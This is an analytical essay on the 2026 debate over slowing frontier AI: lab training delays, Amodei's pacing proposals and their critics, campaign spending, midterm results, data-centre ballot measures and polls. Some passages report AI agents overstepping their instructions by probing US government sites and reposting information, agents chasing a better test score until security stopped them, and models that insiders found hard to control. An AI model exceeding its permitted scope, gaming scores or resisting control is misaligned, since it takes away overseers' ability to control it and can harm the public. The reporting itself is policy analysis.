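| August | OpenAI | part of its frontier training |
| late September to 1 October | OpenAI | training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Anthropic | pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks |
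| November | Anthropic | use of each new frontier model in capabilities research, for 14 days |

These delays were short. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was moving resources from frontier training to safety. Ten days later, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

The September pause followed new incidents in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, they reposted public information elsewhere on the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that no nonpublic information seems to have leaked, and that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again. Days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. The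 company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

By November some employees doubted that delays would be enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, because the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the problem was. OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Anonymous sources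 who talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so the article shows that the disagreement exists but not how many people are on each side.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it he announced the last two delays in the table and proposed a law requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside each company, and limits on the speed of self-improvement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

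The precautionary camp was unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might lead to the dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. In *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is close to the year or two Amodei hoped for in September, but the true delay would be shorter because staff could keep working with older models during each wait.

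Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so the group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with Beijing. If that failed, it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. The group's disagreement with Amodei is therefore mostly factual, over how long the safety research will take and whether China would agree to a deal.

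### The case against slowing down

President Trump thinks the fears are overblown. In September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" (Condon). The fear of being overtaken is reasonable, since a rival government with much stronger AI could be dangerous too. But a short delay is less risky the bigger the American lead is, so this fear is a better argument against a slowdown of several years than against one of several weeks.

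Delay also has downsides at home. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a sudden halt could damage the savings of people who have never used it. Sick people could also wait longer for cures that AI might make possible. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Others distrust the motives of the companies asking for rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. An audit that costs $10 million a year could close a company with $20 million in revenue but would barely affect one with $20 billion. The complaint is weaker against laws that exempt small developers. California's 2025 safety law, which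 Anthropic supported, applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But lawmakers can lower such a threshold later, and large companies will have more influence over the details.

Sacks's theory also doesn't explain the researchers well. Coxon gave up his shares, and the employees who spoke to Mills feared that their own executives would put profit before safety. The theory fits the executives better. On the morning Amodei announced the delay and his proposed law, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8%, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the proposals to hurt the company.

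A sceptic can also read the summer's events as reassuring. The agents were trying to get a better test score, Hugging Face stopped them with ordinary security, and the damage was minimal. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect roughly this pattern, in which failures turn up early and defenders learn from them. Amodei answers that the next swarm will be more capable. The defenders will have better tools too, so the outcome depends largely on whether attack or defence improves faster, and a single incident can't show which will.

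Some opponents have targeted safety advocates themselves. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several small non-profits that had criticised it, asking about their funding and their links to Musk, who was suing the company. The non-profits' leaders called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it wanted to know who was behind the groups. The question about money was fair, even if the method was heavy-handed, because much of the funding for AI safety work has come from one foundation, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

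### Campaign money and the midterms

Opponents of state AI regulation had more money for elections than supporters of AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light national rules in place of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. By February 2026, Meta had set aside a reported $65 million for its own committees, mainly for state races. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards and is led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. Brockman was funding opposition to state regulation a few months before OpenAI's chief scientist signed a petition asking the government for help with a slowdown.

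Both networks set up separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans, and their advertisements often had little to do with AI. Leading the Future's early advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law, attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. Voters could turn against Bores because of these advertisements without changing their minds about AI.

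After the midterm elections of 3 November, Lotz wrote that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were building. How many of a committee's candidates won is a poor measure of its influence in a wave election, when most close races go the same way, because the number mostly reflects which party the committee backed. If Democrats win 80% of the close races, a committee that supports 15 Democrats and five Republicans in those races should expect 13 winners, and one that supports five Democrats and 15 Republicans should expect seven, even if neither changes any votes.

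A fairer method is to compare each candidate's result with the swing in similar districts, but this requires many races. If districts typically depart from the national swing by 4 points for local reasons, the average over 20 races has a margin of error of almost 2 points either way. Advertising that moved the vote by 1 point could decide a close race but would be too small to detect in that average. Committees also tend to choose candidates who already look likely to win, which makes their spending seem more effective than it is.

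### What voters were worried about

The clearest votes about AI that day were on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, most of which proposed restricting construction. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

These results don't show how the whole country feels, because measures usually reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, but they are consistent with Gallup's finding that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area. The results are weak evidence of how people view catastrophic risk, because people who expect AI to be harmless may still not want a data centre nearby, and moving it to the next county does nothing for those who fear extinction. But if enough places refuse data centres,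 companies will find it harder to get the computing power they need, which could slow the development of superintelligence even if the opponents never think about it.

People also worry about jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% were concerned about the energy it uses. In a YouGov poll that summer, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race. But it is easy to say yes to each fear a pollster lists, and the answers don't show which one would decide a vote. The ballot measures and polls suggest that bills, land and jobs did more than fear of catastrophe to turn voters against the industry in 2026.

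### Polls of the public and of insiders

The best evidence by party comes from 2025, before the incidents.

| Question | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI safety rules even if development is slower (Gallup) | 80% | 79% | 88% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI well (Pew) | 44% | 54% | 36% |

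Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI. They differed most over whether to trust the government. Republicans trusted it more, probably in part because their party held the White House. A change of president could reverse that gap even if people learned nothing new about AI.

Support for caution also depends on how the question is worded. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, found in 2025 that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Few people will object to a condition like "proven safe", and the question includes nothing they would have to give up. Gallup's question is better because it includes a drawback, slower development, although most people can't picture what they would lose from it. In March 2026, NBC News asked voters to weigh AI's risks against its benefits,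 and 57% said the risks were greater.

In October, Anthropic published a comparison of its staff's and the public's views on AI, based on surveys from August. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Staff see new models first, which should help them judge the trend, but they also chose to work at an AI company and may own shares in it. Although the surveys measured expectations about AI's abilities, not its dangers, people who expect such systems within a few years have more reason to want AI development slowed now.

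### Is AI risk becoming partisan?

The 2025 polls showed little sign of a party split among voters, and the lines among politicians were also unclear. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The administration has resisted a slowdown, but it kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks in 2026 and made OpenAI delay the full rollout of one of its own, as Nolan reported. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence that autumn recommended something like his plan for outside evaluators. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon wants superintelligence banned.

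This could change, as it did for global warming once party leaders took opposite sides on the Kyoto treaty. If Democrats in the new Congress push for restrictions and Trump fights them, voters who have no firm opinion about AI can easily adopt their party's. Two things might prevent that. Data centres annoy people in conservative counties as well as liberal ones, and both sets of campaign donors have been funding politicians in both parties.

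### Did the laboratories converge?

The movement inside the laboratories came soon after new evidence and before the election, as the positivist account of controversies predicts. It also went against the companies' interest in building faster, which makes it more persuasive than a petition from people who had always wanted a pause. But the companies had other reasons to look careful, including pressure from Washington and plans to go public.

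People's views changed most visibly on policy. Altman, Amodei and Musk all came to favour slowing down, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted both voluntary steps and binding rules (Nolan). Nobody published estimates of the probability of catastrophe from both before and after the summer. Hubinger and Marks revealed how worried they and their colleagues were, but neither described changing their minds. Altman and Amodei did describe changing their views, but on the speed of progress and the value of extra time.

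People who agree that AI should go slower also differ widely on how much slower. Amodei's company, Anthropic, will wait 14 days, Lifland wants a pause followed by years of slow progress, and some of the employees who spoke to Mills want training to stop. This is a smaller disagreement than the one between "faster" and "stop", and the executives have moved towards the precautionary camp. Finding out whether their beliefs about the danger have moved as well would take a repeated survey of the same employees. Anthropic has already polled its staff about what AI will be able to do by 2030, and it could also ask them how likely they think a catastrophe is.
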